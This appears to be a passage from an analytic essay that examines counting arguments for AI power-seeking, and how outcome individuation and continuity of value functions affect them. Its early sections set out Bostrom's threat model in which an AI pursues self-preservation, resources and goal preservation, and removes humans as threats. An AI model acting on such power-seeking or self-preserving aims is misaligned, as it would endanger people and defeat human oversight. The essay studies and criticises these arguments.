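# Counting arguments over value functions, and whether similar outcomes receive similar values

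## Value functions and the argument from counting them

In a counting argument, we conclude that an item from a collection probably has a certain property because most items in the collection have it. For example, if ninety of the hundred balls in an urn are red, the next ball drawn will probably be red. Philosophers and AI researchers have applied this reasoning to the aims of artificial agents that nobody has built yet. They consider everything an agent could want and conclude that an agent whose wants we do not know will probably care little for human beings, or will probably try to gain power. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against a related argument about AI systems that would secretly plan against their developers.

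Possible aims don't come in separate units, as balls in an urn do. It is also far from obvious what would make each aim equally likely, as shaking the urn does for each ball. A less familiar difficulty is whether an agent that values one outcome highly will also value almost identical outcomes highly. People who count possible aims often don't say what they assume about this, though their conclusions can depend on it.

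### Value functions and expected utility

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, can represent an agent's aims with a value function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, described as finely as the model allows. Many authors call this function a "utility function", and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls it a "desire function". The numbers attach to whole outcomes, not to objects within them, so the outcome an agent wants most may be one in which it doesn't exist, such as a future where somebody has switched it off.

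Agents seldom know for certain what an act will bring about. The standard remedy is to average. Multiply the value of each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it, and add up the products; the sum is the act's expected utility. In symbols,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · V(W),

where W runs over the outcomes, V(W) is the value of W, and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theorists disagree about how to work out P_A when an act is evidence for something it does not cause, but, as Gallow points out, both main camps tell the agent to maximise a sum of this kind.

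Two agents prefer a row of paperclips to a heap of staples, and the staples to an empty field. The first values these three outcomes at 1, 0.4 and 0, and the second at 1, 0.6 and 0. Each must pick one of three acts.

| Act | Chance of paperclips | Chance of staples | Chance of empty field | Expected utility, first agent | Expected utility, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
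| Gamble | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The first agent gambles. The second takes the mixed act, because its expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. They rank the outcomes in the same order but choose differently, because a value function also specifies how much better one outcome is than another. Only the ratios between these differences affect choices, so adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, changes no choice. This is why Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, can confine all values to the range from 0 to 1 when the number of outcomes is finite.

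The same apparatus also covers instrumental goals, the things an agent pursues for the sake of something else. An agent that values only paperclips doesn't value steel for its own sake, but it may prefer a situation in which it has steel. Tarsney derives instrumental goals from final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake) by giving each such situation the expected utility of the best plan available from there on. He grants that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, though not one about the content of the agent's final goals.

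### From a space of minds to a prediction

The idea behind the counting arguments began in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asked his readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. In the passage that Gallow quotes, humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner, inside a larger but still tiny circle for biological life, and minds in general take up the rest. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should guess at a machine's motives by imagining what a person would want in its place. Bostrom (2012) begins *The Superintelligent Will* with a similar picture. He remarks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we measure personalities on a human scale, and that they are close neighbours among all possible minds.

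Bostrom then states two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for weak constraints. For instance, a very simple system might lack the memory to hold very complex goals. His usual examples are a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible.

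Orthogonality feeds the first counting argument, which is about what the agent ultimately wants.

1. The agent acts so as to maximise expected utility under some value function.
2. Its intelligence does not settle which: an equally intelligent agent could have any value function.
3. Most value functions rank futures that are good for humans low, in the sense that some other future within the agent's reach stands above them.
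4. If we know of nothing that favours some value functions over others, we should expect the agent's function to have the properties that most value functions have.
5. We know of nothing that does.
6. So the agent will probably rank futures that are good for humans below some other future that it could bring about.

"Low" has to be read as premise 3 explains it. If we treat all outcomes alike, a given future is as likely to fall in the top half of the agent's ranking as in the bottom half, so random aims don't especially disfavour it. But a sufficiently capable agent pursues the outcome it ranks highest, and any particular future is seldom that outcome.

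The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is about means. Bostrom argues that certain things would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers grouped much of this list under the term "power".

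1. The agent acts so as to maximise expected utility under some value function, and we know nothing about which.
2. In many of the decisions it will face, one option would gain it power: more resources, more security, or more ways of affecting what happens.
3. Most value functions give that option a higher expected utility than its alternatives.
4. If we know of nothing that favours some value functions over others, we should expect the agent's function to have the properties that most value functions have.
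5. So the agent will probably choose to gain power.

Bostrom combines the two theses. A machine whose only goal was to compute more digits of pi would have no ill will toward anyone, but in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and humans are both a possible threat and a physical resource. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he went on to suggest that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating such a machine. Gallow observes that Bostrom never formulates a careful argument for this conclusion, so any list of premises is a reconstruction. Neither list above establishes catastrophe by itself, because an agent may seek power and fail, or succeed without greatly harming anyone else.

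The reconstruction shows that Bostrom's theses support only part of the argument. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice, and Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One can accept all this and still expect the machines people actually build to have a narrow and familiar set of aims. Bostrom also says that we could predict an agent's goals without counting if its designers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, or if it inherited its goals from a human brain that it copies. If we know either of these things, the claim that we know nothing about the agent's value function is false. Gallow finds it a fair worry that training an agent for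 a task makes a desire to do that task more likely, but sets the worry aside to see what would follow if the desires really were random.

Instrumental convergence also does not establish the premise about power, for two reasons. First, a wide range of goals need not be most goals. Second, as Gallow stresses, something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't spend his life trying to get it, since he values the time more and might well fail. The premise has to concern the whole option, including its drawbacks and risks.

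### What "most" leaves open

Both arguments depend on a claim about most value functions, and that claim has no definite meaning until someone makes three choices. The choices are easy to miss in Yudkowsky's map, because areas on a sheet of paper can be compared by eye.

Counting value functions requires deciding what counts as one outcome, and the result depends on that decision even when nothing about the agent changes. Suppose there are three outcomes: a future that is good for humans, a future full of paperclips and an empty universe. If every strict ranking of them is equally likely, the human future comes top one time in three. If we instead distinguish a hundred arrangements of the paperclips, there are 102 outcomes, and if every ranking of those is equally likely, the human future comes top about 1 per cent of the time. If we treat the paperclips as one outcome again but distinguish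 a hundred good human futures by who lives next door to whom, one of those futures comes top about 98 per cent of the time.

A counting argument also requires a probability distribution over the value functions. There are infinitely many value functions, even over two outcomes, so these arguments compare probabilities rather than counts. Suppose an agent values paperclips at 1 and an empty field at 0, and must choose between staples for certain and a coin toss between the other two. It takes the staples if it values them above 0.5. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance of that is one half. If the value is instead the square of a number drawn uniformly from the same range, the chance falls to about 29 per cent. Both distributions cover every value between 0 and 1, and which one to trust is a separate dispute.

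We still have to choose how the values of different outcomes are related, because our beliefs about each outcome separately don't settle this. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each of two outcomes, that doesn't determine how often their values differ by more than 0.5. If the values are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the other, they differ by that much a quarter of the time. If the two outcomes always receive the same value, they never do. If they always receive opposite values (0.9 for one whenever the other gets 0.1), they do half the time.

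The human future's chance of being the agent's favourite dropped to 1 per cent because each of the hundred arrangements of paperclips had its own chance. If an agent must value all the arrangements equally, they count as one outcome, and the human future's chance returns to one in three, however finely we describe the paperclips. If the agent tends to value them similarly but not identically, the chance is between 1 per cent and one in three.

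Gallow assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, but Tarsney does not. Tarsney interprets "most final goals" in terms of an agent with a randomly generated value function, and requires that swapping values between outcomes not change how likely an assignment of values is. This condition is meant to express ignorance, and it allows the values of different outcomes to be correlated. But it treats every pair of outcomes alike, so the values of two nearly identical arrangements of paperclips are no more closely correlated with each other than either is with the value of an empty universe.

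Bostrom discusses a character of Derek Parfit's who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. This man assigns very different values to two futures that differ only in whether a severe pain falls on a Monday or a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether that is irrational and says only that it need not be unintelligent. On his account of intelligence, an agent with such a value function could be as good at planning as any other, so orthogonality gives us no reason to leave it out of the count.

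### The two rows of paperclips

In a simple example, an agent can either stop now and have a row of paperclips, or first gain resources and then choose among the same row of paperclips, a heap of staples and an empty field. The resources are certain to arrive, and the agent knows all this in advance. Gaining them looks like a small case of gaining power, since it seems to keep the agent's original option and add two more.

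How many outcomes there are depends on what the model records.

| What the agent does | Recording only the final scene | Recording the history as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stops now | Row of paperclips | Row of paperclips, without extra resources |
| Gains resources, chooses paperclips | Row of paperclips | Row of paperclips, after gaining resources |
| Gains resources, chooses staples | Heap of staples | Heap of staples, after gaining resources |
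| Gains resources, chooses the field | Empty field | Empty field, after gaining resources |

The middle column contains three outcomes and the right-hand column four. Gallow calls a decision small-world if different acts can lead to the same outcome, as in the middle column, and grand-world if they never can, as in the right-hand column. On either description, the agent compares the value of stopping with the value of the best thing it could choose later. On the coarser description, the value of the same row of paperclips appears on both sides of that comparison, whereas on the finer one the two sides involve different outcomes, which may have different values.

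Much reasoning about power has this structure, including Tarsney's treatment of survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it faces a single fixed set of chances over outcomes. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent could secure the same chances by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Like the paperclip argument, this one depends on the chances being the same.

We have some reason to treat the two rows as one outcome, since the clips are of the same make and lie in the same order, and we couldn't tell the rows apart in a photograph. But an agent may care about differences that a photograph wouldn't show. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. For that agent, milk that arrives after a detour to hoard resources is a worse result, even though it is the same milk. An agent could also object to having taken the resources,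 or take pride in it. If we count two outcomes, we still have to decide whether an agent that values one row at 0.9 could value the other at 0.1, and how much probability to give value functions like that.

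## When two outcomes are interchangeable, and whether a rational agent must value them equally

Calling the two rows of paperclips interchangeable can mean that the outcomes are exactly alike (the qualitative standard), that the agent can't tell them apart (the representational standard), or that their differences give nobody a good reason to prefer one (the justification standard). A pair of outcomes can meet one standard and fail another, so it matters which one a counting argument uses.

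### What "interchangeable" can mean

Two outcomes meet the qualitative standard if every general description that fits one also fits the other. For example, two paperclips might match atom for atom. A complete description that didn't name the clips would then fit both the actual world and a world in which each clip had always been where the other one is. Some philosophers conclude that these are the same outcome, in which case there is nothing for the agent to value differently. The clips must always have been in each other's places, because if somebody switched them, the new history would contain a switch that the old one lacks.

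Two outcomes meet the representational standard if the agent's model of the world gives both the same description, as it might if the agent sees only through a blurry camera. The agent then values them equally because it has only one description to attach a value to. This equality comes from a limit on what the agent can represent, and it may not last if the agent learns to tell the outcomes apart. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a broad possibility is the average of the values of the narrower possibilities it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent's model has a single entry for the row of paperclips, with a value of 0.5. The agent then learns to distinguish a row it kept at once from a row it kept after gaining resources, and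 thinks them equally likely. It could now value each at 0.5, or one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, since both pairs average to 0.5.

Two outcomes are interchangeable under the justification standard if no difference between them could make it reasonable to prefer one. Applying this standard requires a view about which differences matter, and people disagree about that. But we need this standard to criticise an agent for caring about a difference it sees.

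A simulated paperclip can be interchangeable with a steel one by one standard but not by another. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible should count clips in a computer simulation, or clips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any real paper. A steel clip and a simulated copy differ qualitatively, since one is a piece of metal and the other is a pattern of activity in a computer, but an agent inside the simulation might be unable to tell which it has. Whether the difference could justify a preference depends on why anyone would want paperclips.

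| Standard | Identical clips in each other's places | Steel clip and simulated copy | Row kept at once and row kept after gaining resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualitative difference | Interchangeable | Different | Different, because the histories differ |
| No difference the agent can represent | Interchangeable, unless the agent labels individual clips | Interchangeable if the agent can't tell which it has | Interchangeable if the agent's model omits how it came to have the row |
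| No difference that could justify a preference | Interchangeable on almost any view | Depends on what makes paperclips worth having | Depends on whether taking the resources matters in itself |

The last column affects what we should predict. An agent that values the two rows equally loses nothing by gaining resources, so it would never strictly prefer to stop, but an agent that values them differently might.

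### Broome's argument for requirements of indifference

David Hume held that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two ways of following him. Extreme Humeans think that rationality doesn't constrain preferences at all. Moderate Humeans think that no preference is irrational by itself, but that some preferences are irrational in combination. For instance, they accept transitivity, so they think someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. They also think that if you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts themselves, you must not prefer the second act. A moderate Humean would not object to an agent that valued one row of paperclips at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

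Broome argues, there and in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, that nobody can consistently remain a moderate Humean. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. No value function fits these preferences, because the number for staying home would have to be higher than itself.

Maurice has an explanation. If he stays home when he could have gone mountaineering he will look like a coward, but he won't if the alternative was Rome. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes, "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering". His ranking is now:

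home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering.

The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices, which no longer form a cycle. Redescribing outcomes in this way is often sensible. Mamou recalls the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, the guest takes the small one to leave the big one for the host. Nobody would call the guest irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange.

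Broome's worry is that nothing tells us where to stop. Mamou's reconstruction of the argument has seven steps, which we can put as follows.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they form a cycle.
3. If we split staying home into two outcomes, the cycle disappears, so Maurice doesn't violate transitivity after all.
4. If we may split outcomes however we like, we can remove any cycle in this way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
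5. There are two ways to prevent this. Either rationality limits which outcomes we may count as distinct, or it sometimes requires people to be indifferent between distinct outcomes.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept either, because each would condemn a preference taken by itself.
7. So a moderate Humean has to give up the claim that rationality constrains preferences, and becomes an extreme one.

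The fourth step is easy to check with an example. Suppose someone has ten options and tells us which they would choose from each of the 45 pairs. If we describe every outcome as "this option, having turned down that one", there are 90 outcomes, and each appears in exactly one choice. We can then give the value 1 to every outcome the person chooses and 0 to every outcome they reject, and this value function fits their choices, whatever those choices are.

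Transitivity still constrains preferences among the 90 outcomes, but only in comparisons that nobody could be offered as a choice. For example, Maurice's new ranking commits him to preferring "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. We can't offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. This is why Broome's conclusion is about practical preferences, the ones a person could act on.

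Counting arguments assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In a grand-world decision, each outcome records the act that led to it, so for any act, some value function ranks that act's outcomes highest. This assumption therefore rules out no choice by itself, and any prediction has to come from the probabilities we give to the different value functions.

Broome offers two remedies, both based on the justification standard. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. His requirement of indifference lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires us to value them equally unless such a difference exists. In the paperclip example, the two rows would be one outcome under the principle and two outcomes with the same value under the requirement, so the agent would have no reason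 to stop in either case.

That holds only if the way the agent came to have the row can't justify a preference. Broome's remedies don't settle whether it can. Avoiding a reputation for cowardice seems to be a reason for a preference, and if it is one, Maurice may treat staying home as two different outcomes. Not having taken resources that other people needed also seems to be a reason. So someone could accept everything Broome says and still allow a rational agent to value the two rows very differently.

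### Humean replies

Moderate Humeans dispute the sixth step. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, agrees with Broome that transitivity can't constrain anybody who recognises no requirements of indifference. But he denies that these have to be requirements of rationality, because a person's own values can supply them. Someone committed to treating people impartially has to be indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in which of two strangers gets a benefit. Transitivity then limits what else that person can prefer.

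Bradley's reply is a good defence of moderate Humeanism, but it is little help in predicting an unknown agent. We can say which outcomes an impartial person must value equally because we know the person is impartial. In a counting argument, we are supposed to know nothing about what the agent values, so we don't know which outcomes its values would make it treat alike.

James Dreier, whose reply Mamou also reports, thinks Broome's remedies are too strict. Maurice can never face a choice between going mountaineering and staying home having turned down Rome, but Dreier would ask him which he prefers. If Maurice prefers staying home, he really cares about what he turned down and his choices are rational, but they are not rational if he simply never noticed that his preferences were circular.

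Mamou objects with two variations. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason: going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem just as reasonable as his, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, since she likes skiing better than staying home whatever else was on offer. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to pass the test, and passing it has little to do with why she chooses as she does. The obvious repair is to ask each person about the outcome they split. Mauricette splits Rome, so we would ask whether she prefers Rome, having turned down mountaineering, to staying home, and her reasons suggest that she does. Mamou considers a repair along these lines and finds it too demanding, because people would have to check many impossible comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

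Mamou's own reply is that Broome asks decision theory to settle something outside its scope. When we apply the theory, we assume that the description of the outcomes already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say this of the three-outcome description or the four-outcome one, but not both. If the three-outcome description is complete, his preferences are inconsistent, and if the four-outcome description is complete, they aren't. Moderate Humeans make a claim about preferences after the description has been chosen, so they can accept limits on redescription without contradicting themselves. Mamou admits that a different argument against Humeans might succeed at the earlier stage, when we decide how to describe the choice.

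Broome's argument still shows that calling an agent's preferences consistent means nothing unless something limits how finely we split outcomes. He hasn't shown that rationality sets this limit. It could depend on what the particular agent cares about, in which case different agents will have different limits.

### Tuesdays and the one-mile limit

Preferences that seem entirely unjustified raise the question about rationality more directly. The standard example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the passage that Petersen quotes, the man would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as anyone would.

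Parfit also describes a Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about other people's welfare only if they are within a mile. Chappell (2007), in *Examples of irrational desires*, thinks we can judge preferences like the Tuesday man's irrational because they make arbitrary distinctions and fail to treat like cases alike. The altruist can represent the difference between a person just inside the limit and one just outside it. Chappell objects that this difference doesn't justify caring about only one of them, so he is applying the justification standard.

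Ignorance can't excuse either of them. Parfit (2001) separates what we have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to want, which depends on our beliefs. In his example, a hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning may be rational to jump into a canal, though the guest has no reason to. Parfit says the two coincide for someone who knows the relevant facts. The Tuesday man knows them, so if he has no reason to prefer the worse pain, he has no mistaken belief that could make the preference rational.

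Bradley disagrees. If the man accepts that pains on Tuesday and Wednesday should count equally, his preference is inconsistent with that belief. If he doesn't, Bradley thinks he is no more irrational than someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry simply because it is chocolate. He may be wrong about what is worth caring about, but Bradley doesn't count that as irrationality.

Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* takes the man's side and begins by working out what his life would be like. Petersen retells her story of Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and try to cancel. She has to prevent this in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Street describes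 her as a person at war with herself. Petersen thinks this makes Hortense instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own standards, because she changes her final goals twice a week, and Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals among the things that almost any agent has reason to do.

But the war results from the change at midnight. As Chappell (2009) notes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, such changes of preference complicate the case. We can remove them by imagining someone who gives Tuesday's pains no weight even while they are happening. If p_d is the amount of pain on day d, this person's value function could be

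V(W) = −Σ p_d, adding up every day in W except the Tuesdays.

Suppose a person assigns a value of 0 to ten units of pain on a Tuesday and a value of −1 to one unit on a Wednesday. The person's preferences are transitive and stay the same all week, and they do not violate the axioms of decision theory.

So the case against this person has to rest on the claim that Tuesdays don't matter, and Humeans deny that rationality requires accepting claims of that kind. If Parfit and Chappell are right, we could leave such value functions out when counting those of fully rational agents. But counting arguments are about intelligent agents, and Bostrom's remark that the Tuesday man need not be unintelligent applies to this person too.

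### Valuing outcomes through their properties

An agent may also value two outcomes equally because of how it forms its preferences, whether or not rationality requires it. People usually have reasons for their preferences. In Wolfgang Schwarz's example, someone might prefer coffee for its taste or for its caffeine. The standard model in applied decision analysis represents each alternative by a list of its relevant properties and assigns values to the lists.

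Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, build a theory of preference on the same idea. They call the properties that affect an agent's preferences "motivationally salient". In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they add a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent prefers one alternative to another if this relation ranks the first's combination of motivating properties above the second's.

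If we write M(W) for the set of motivating properties that outcome W has, and use numbers for the ranking, then

V(W) = f(M(W)),

where f gives a number to each combination. Two outcomes with the same motivating properties have the same M, so they get the same value. For example, if an agent cares only about how many paperclips there are at the end, both of our rows get the same value, however much their histories differ.

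This is a different sort of "must" from Broome's. Broome thinks an agent could value two outcomes differently and be at fault. On Dietrich and List's theory, the agent couldn't value them differently unless it cared about some property that only one of them had. That property can be anything, including "falls on a Tuesday" or "came after a detour to gain resources". *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) explicitly allows properties that relate an option to the context of the choice, so "turned down mountaineering" can be one of the properties Maurice cares about.

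The theory also suggests a test for whether someone is using redescription as an excuse. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, his other choices should reflect it, such as whether he stays home when friends invite him to go white-water rafting. A value function that gives every outcome its own unrelated number produces no such pattern across choices. If we assume that a few properties determine how an agent values outcomes, we exclude most possible value functions, because they don't treat outcomes with the same properties alike.

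### Whether a more sophisticated agent is indifferent more often

People often expect a very intelligent machine to make finer distinctions than we do. Its preferences might be sophisticated, in the sense that they depend on fine details of outcomes. Bradley explains why agents with limited time and computing power don't use very detailed descriptions. A description that leaves out relevant features leads to bad decisions, but one that includes everything takes too long to use. A machine with more computing power could use more detail. It could remember which row followed a detour and value the two rows differently.

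An agent could also ignore the difference between two outcomes. Suppose its model describes each outcome by 20 yes-or-no properties, which gives 1,048,576 outcomes. If the agent cares about only three of these properties, its value function has at most eight different values, and each combination of the three covers 131,072 outcomes that the agent values equally. If the model grows to 40 properties, there are about 1.1 trillion outcomes, a million times as many, but there are still at most eight values as long as the agent cares about only the same three properties.

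With other goals, every gain in precision gives the agent new preferences. An agent like Gallow's milk deliverer, which cares about arriving as soon as possible, values outcomes only by arrival time. It can distinguish 3,600 arrival times within an hour if its clock counts seconds, and 3.6 million if its clock counts milliseconds. If a detour to gain resources takes any time, a precise enough clock will show that it delayed the delivery, and the agent will prefer to go straight there unless the resources make up the time.

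Better reasoning can also lead an agent to treat outcomes alike that it used to treat differently. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in which people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, most preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as letting 400 people die, most preferred the gamble. Both descriptions imply the same number of deaths, and someone who noticed this and cared only about that number would make the same choice both times.

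*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on an online forum, makes a more ambitious version of this argument. It argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, so an agent vastly more intelligent than any human would also give up arbitrary preferences. The comparison with the disease experiment is weak, because people in the experiment could correct themselves by doing a subtraction, while the Tuesday man already knows that the pains are equally bad to undergo and has no calculation to correct. We could conclude that intelligence would change his mind only if we defined it to include an ability to recognise what is worth caring about, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out.

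An agent that learns more about the world may also have to decide what its goals cover. A machine that has never heard of computer simulations can want more paperclips without having any view about simulated ones. Once it understands simulations, it has to decide whether simulated paperclips count, and Petersen points out that nobody could program all such answers in advance. One machine might decide that only structure matters and treat steel and simulated paperclips as interchangeable. Another, with the same original instruction and knowledge, might decide that a paperclip has to be made of physical material and give simulated ones no value.

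## When two outcomes are close, and what it means to value them similarly

Suppose two futures each contain a single paperclip, and one clip is a hundredth of a millimetre longer than the other. An agent that can measure the difference can tell the futures apart, so they aren't interchangeable by the representational standard. We might still expect an agent that wants one future to want the other about as much. But "similar outcomes have similar values" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support another.

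### Four claims

If each future in a set contains one paperclip, we can define the distance between two futures as the difference in length between their paperclips.

The first claim is that interchangeable outcomes have equal value. Our measure of distance ignores colour, so a red clip and a blue clip of the same length are at distance zero. An agent that satisfies the claim values them equally. The claim does not restrict how the agent values two clips whose lengths differ, however slightly.

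The second claim is continuity, which means that the value changes little if the outcome changes little enough. More exactly, for any outcome W and any margin ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every outcome within δ of W has a value within ε of V(W). We choose the margin first, and δ can then be as small as necessary.

The third claim puts a limit on how fast the value can change. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz bound:

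|V(W) − V(W′)| ≤ L · d(W, W′),

where d is the distance between the two outcomes and L is a fixed number. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, two clips that are 2 mm apart can differ in value by at most 0.1. Any function that obeys such a bound is continuous, and any continuous function gives equal values to outcomes at distance zero.

Three examples show how much these claims differ. The graded agent's value rises evenly from 0 for a 20 mm clip to 1 for a 40 mm clip. The steep agent's value rises evenly from 0 at 29.99 mm to 1 at 30 mm. The threshold agent gives 0 to every clip shorter than 30 mm and 1 to all the rest.

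| Agent | Value at 29.99 mm | Value at 29.995 mm | Value at 30 mm | Continuous? | Smallest L that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.4995 | 0.49975 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.05 per mm |
| Steep | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | 100 per mm |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | None |

The steep agent satisfies continuity, yet a change of a hundredth of a millimetre can move its value from the worst to the best. So to argue that an agent will treat nearly identical outcomes nearly alike, we need a Lipschitz bound with a modest L, not just continuity. We also have to say what range the values cover, since multiplying all of an agent's values by 1,000 multiplies L by 1,000 without changing any of its choices.

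The fourth claim, correlation, is that learning an agent's value for one outcome shifts our estimate of its value for others, most strongly for similar ones. Gallow denies this when he assumes independence, which he states as a condition on our probabilities. Values are correlated only relative to someone's uncertainty about them, whereas continuity is a property of a single value function, whatever anyone knows about it.

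An agent's values for similar outcomes can be correlated even if its value function is discontinuous. Suppose we are certain that an agent has a threshold, and we think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 mm. The agent values a 50 mm clip and a 51 mm clip differently only if the threshold falls between them, which has a probability of 1 per cent. Learning its value for one clip therefore almost settles its value for the other (the correlation is about 0.98), even though we know its value function has a jump.

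Conversely, if every value function we think possible obeys the same strict Lipschitz bound, the values of close outcomes can't differ much, so they must be strongly correlated unless we already know them almost exactly.

### The axiom called "continuity"

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some function. One of the axioms, usually called continuity, concerns small changes in the probabilities of outcomes, not small differences between the outcomes themselves. An agent can therefore maximise expected utility without valuing close outcomes similarly.

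Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, calls the axiom "mixture continuity". Suppose an agent prefers lottery P to lottery Q, and Q to lottery R, and that a mixture of P and R gives R with probability t and P otherwise. Some values of t make the mixture at least as good as Q, and some make Q at least as good as the mixture. The axiom requires both sets of values to be closed, meaning that each contains its own limits. An agent that prefers paperclips to staples and staples to an empty field would violate the axiom if it switched to preferring staples as soon as there was any chance, however small, of getting the empty field instead of paperclips.

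Now let P be a 30 mm clip for certain, R a 29.999 mm clip for certain, and Q a heap of staples, and suppose the agent values them at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The mixture is worth

0.9(1 − t) + 0.1t = 0.9 − 0.8t,

which equals 0.4 when t is 0.625. Below that the agent prefers the mixture, above it the staples, and at exactly 0.625 it is indifferent. The axiom holds, even though a thousandth of a millimetre has cost the clip most of its value. It would hold for any other three numbers too, because the expected utility of a mixture changes evenly with t.

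The axiom is about small changes in the probability of getting an outcome. Moving t from 0.50 to 0.51 is a small change even if P and R have nothing in common, but shortening a clip slightly doesn't change t. The same calculation works if the two clips are interchangeable, so the axiom doesn't make an agent value interchangeable outcomes equally. It also can't give us correlation, because it constrains one agent's preferences, and correlation concerns our beliefs about which agent we have.

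Different kinds of continuity are easy to confuse because they share a name. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, complain that choice theorists use "continuous" in many senses without saying which. Some of these senses depend on which options are near one another, but mixture continuity depends only on which numbers between 0 and 1 are. Hosoya notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore needs no notion of nearness among outcomes.

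Getting a continuous value function requires a stronger axiom. In one version, if one sequence of lotteries approaches P, another approaches Q, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then P must be at least as good as Q. The threshold agent violates this axiom. It prefers a coin toss between a 30 mm clip and an empty field to a guaranteed clip of 29.9 mm, 29.99 mm, 29.999 mm, and so on. These lengths approach 30 mm, but the agent prefers a guaranteed 30 mm clip to the coin toss.

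Hosoya shows that, together with the usual independence axiom (mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them), this rule is equivalent to having a continuous and bounded value function. If values have no upper limit, a prize with a probability of one in 2ⁿ can be worth more than 2ⁿ, so the lottery stays attractive as the chance of winning approaches zero. But economists often want to use unbounded functions, such as √x and log x for an amount of money x. Hosoya therefore applies the rule only within each of a growing series of regions that together cover all the outcomes, and proves that this weaker requirement, with independence, is equivalent to continuity alone. The threshold agent fails even the weaker requirement, though it satisfies every axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern used.

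### Every claim needs a measure of distance

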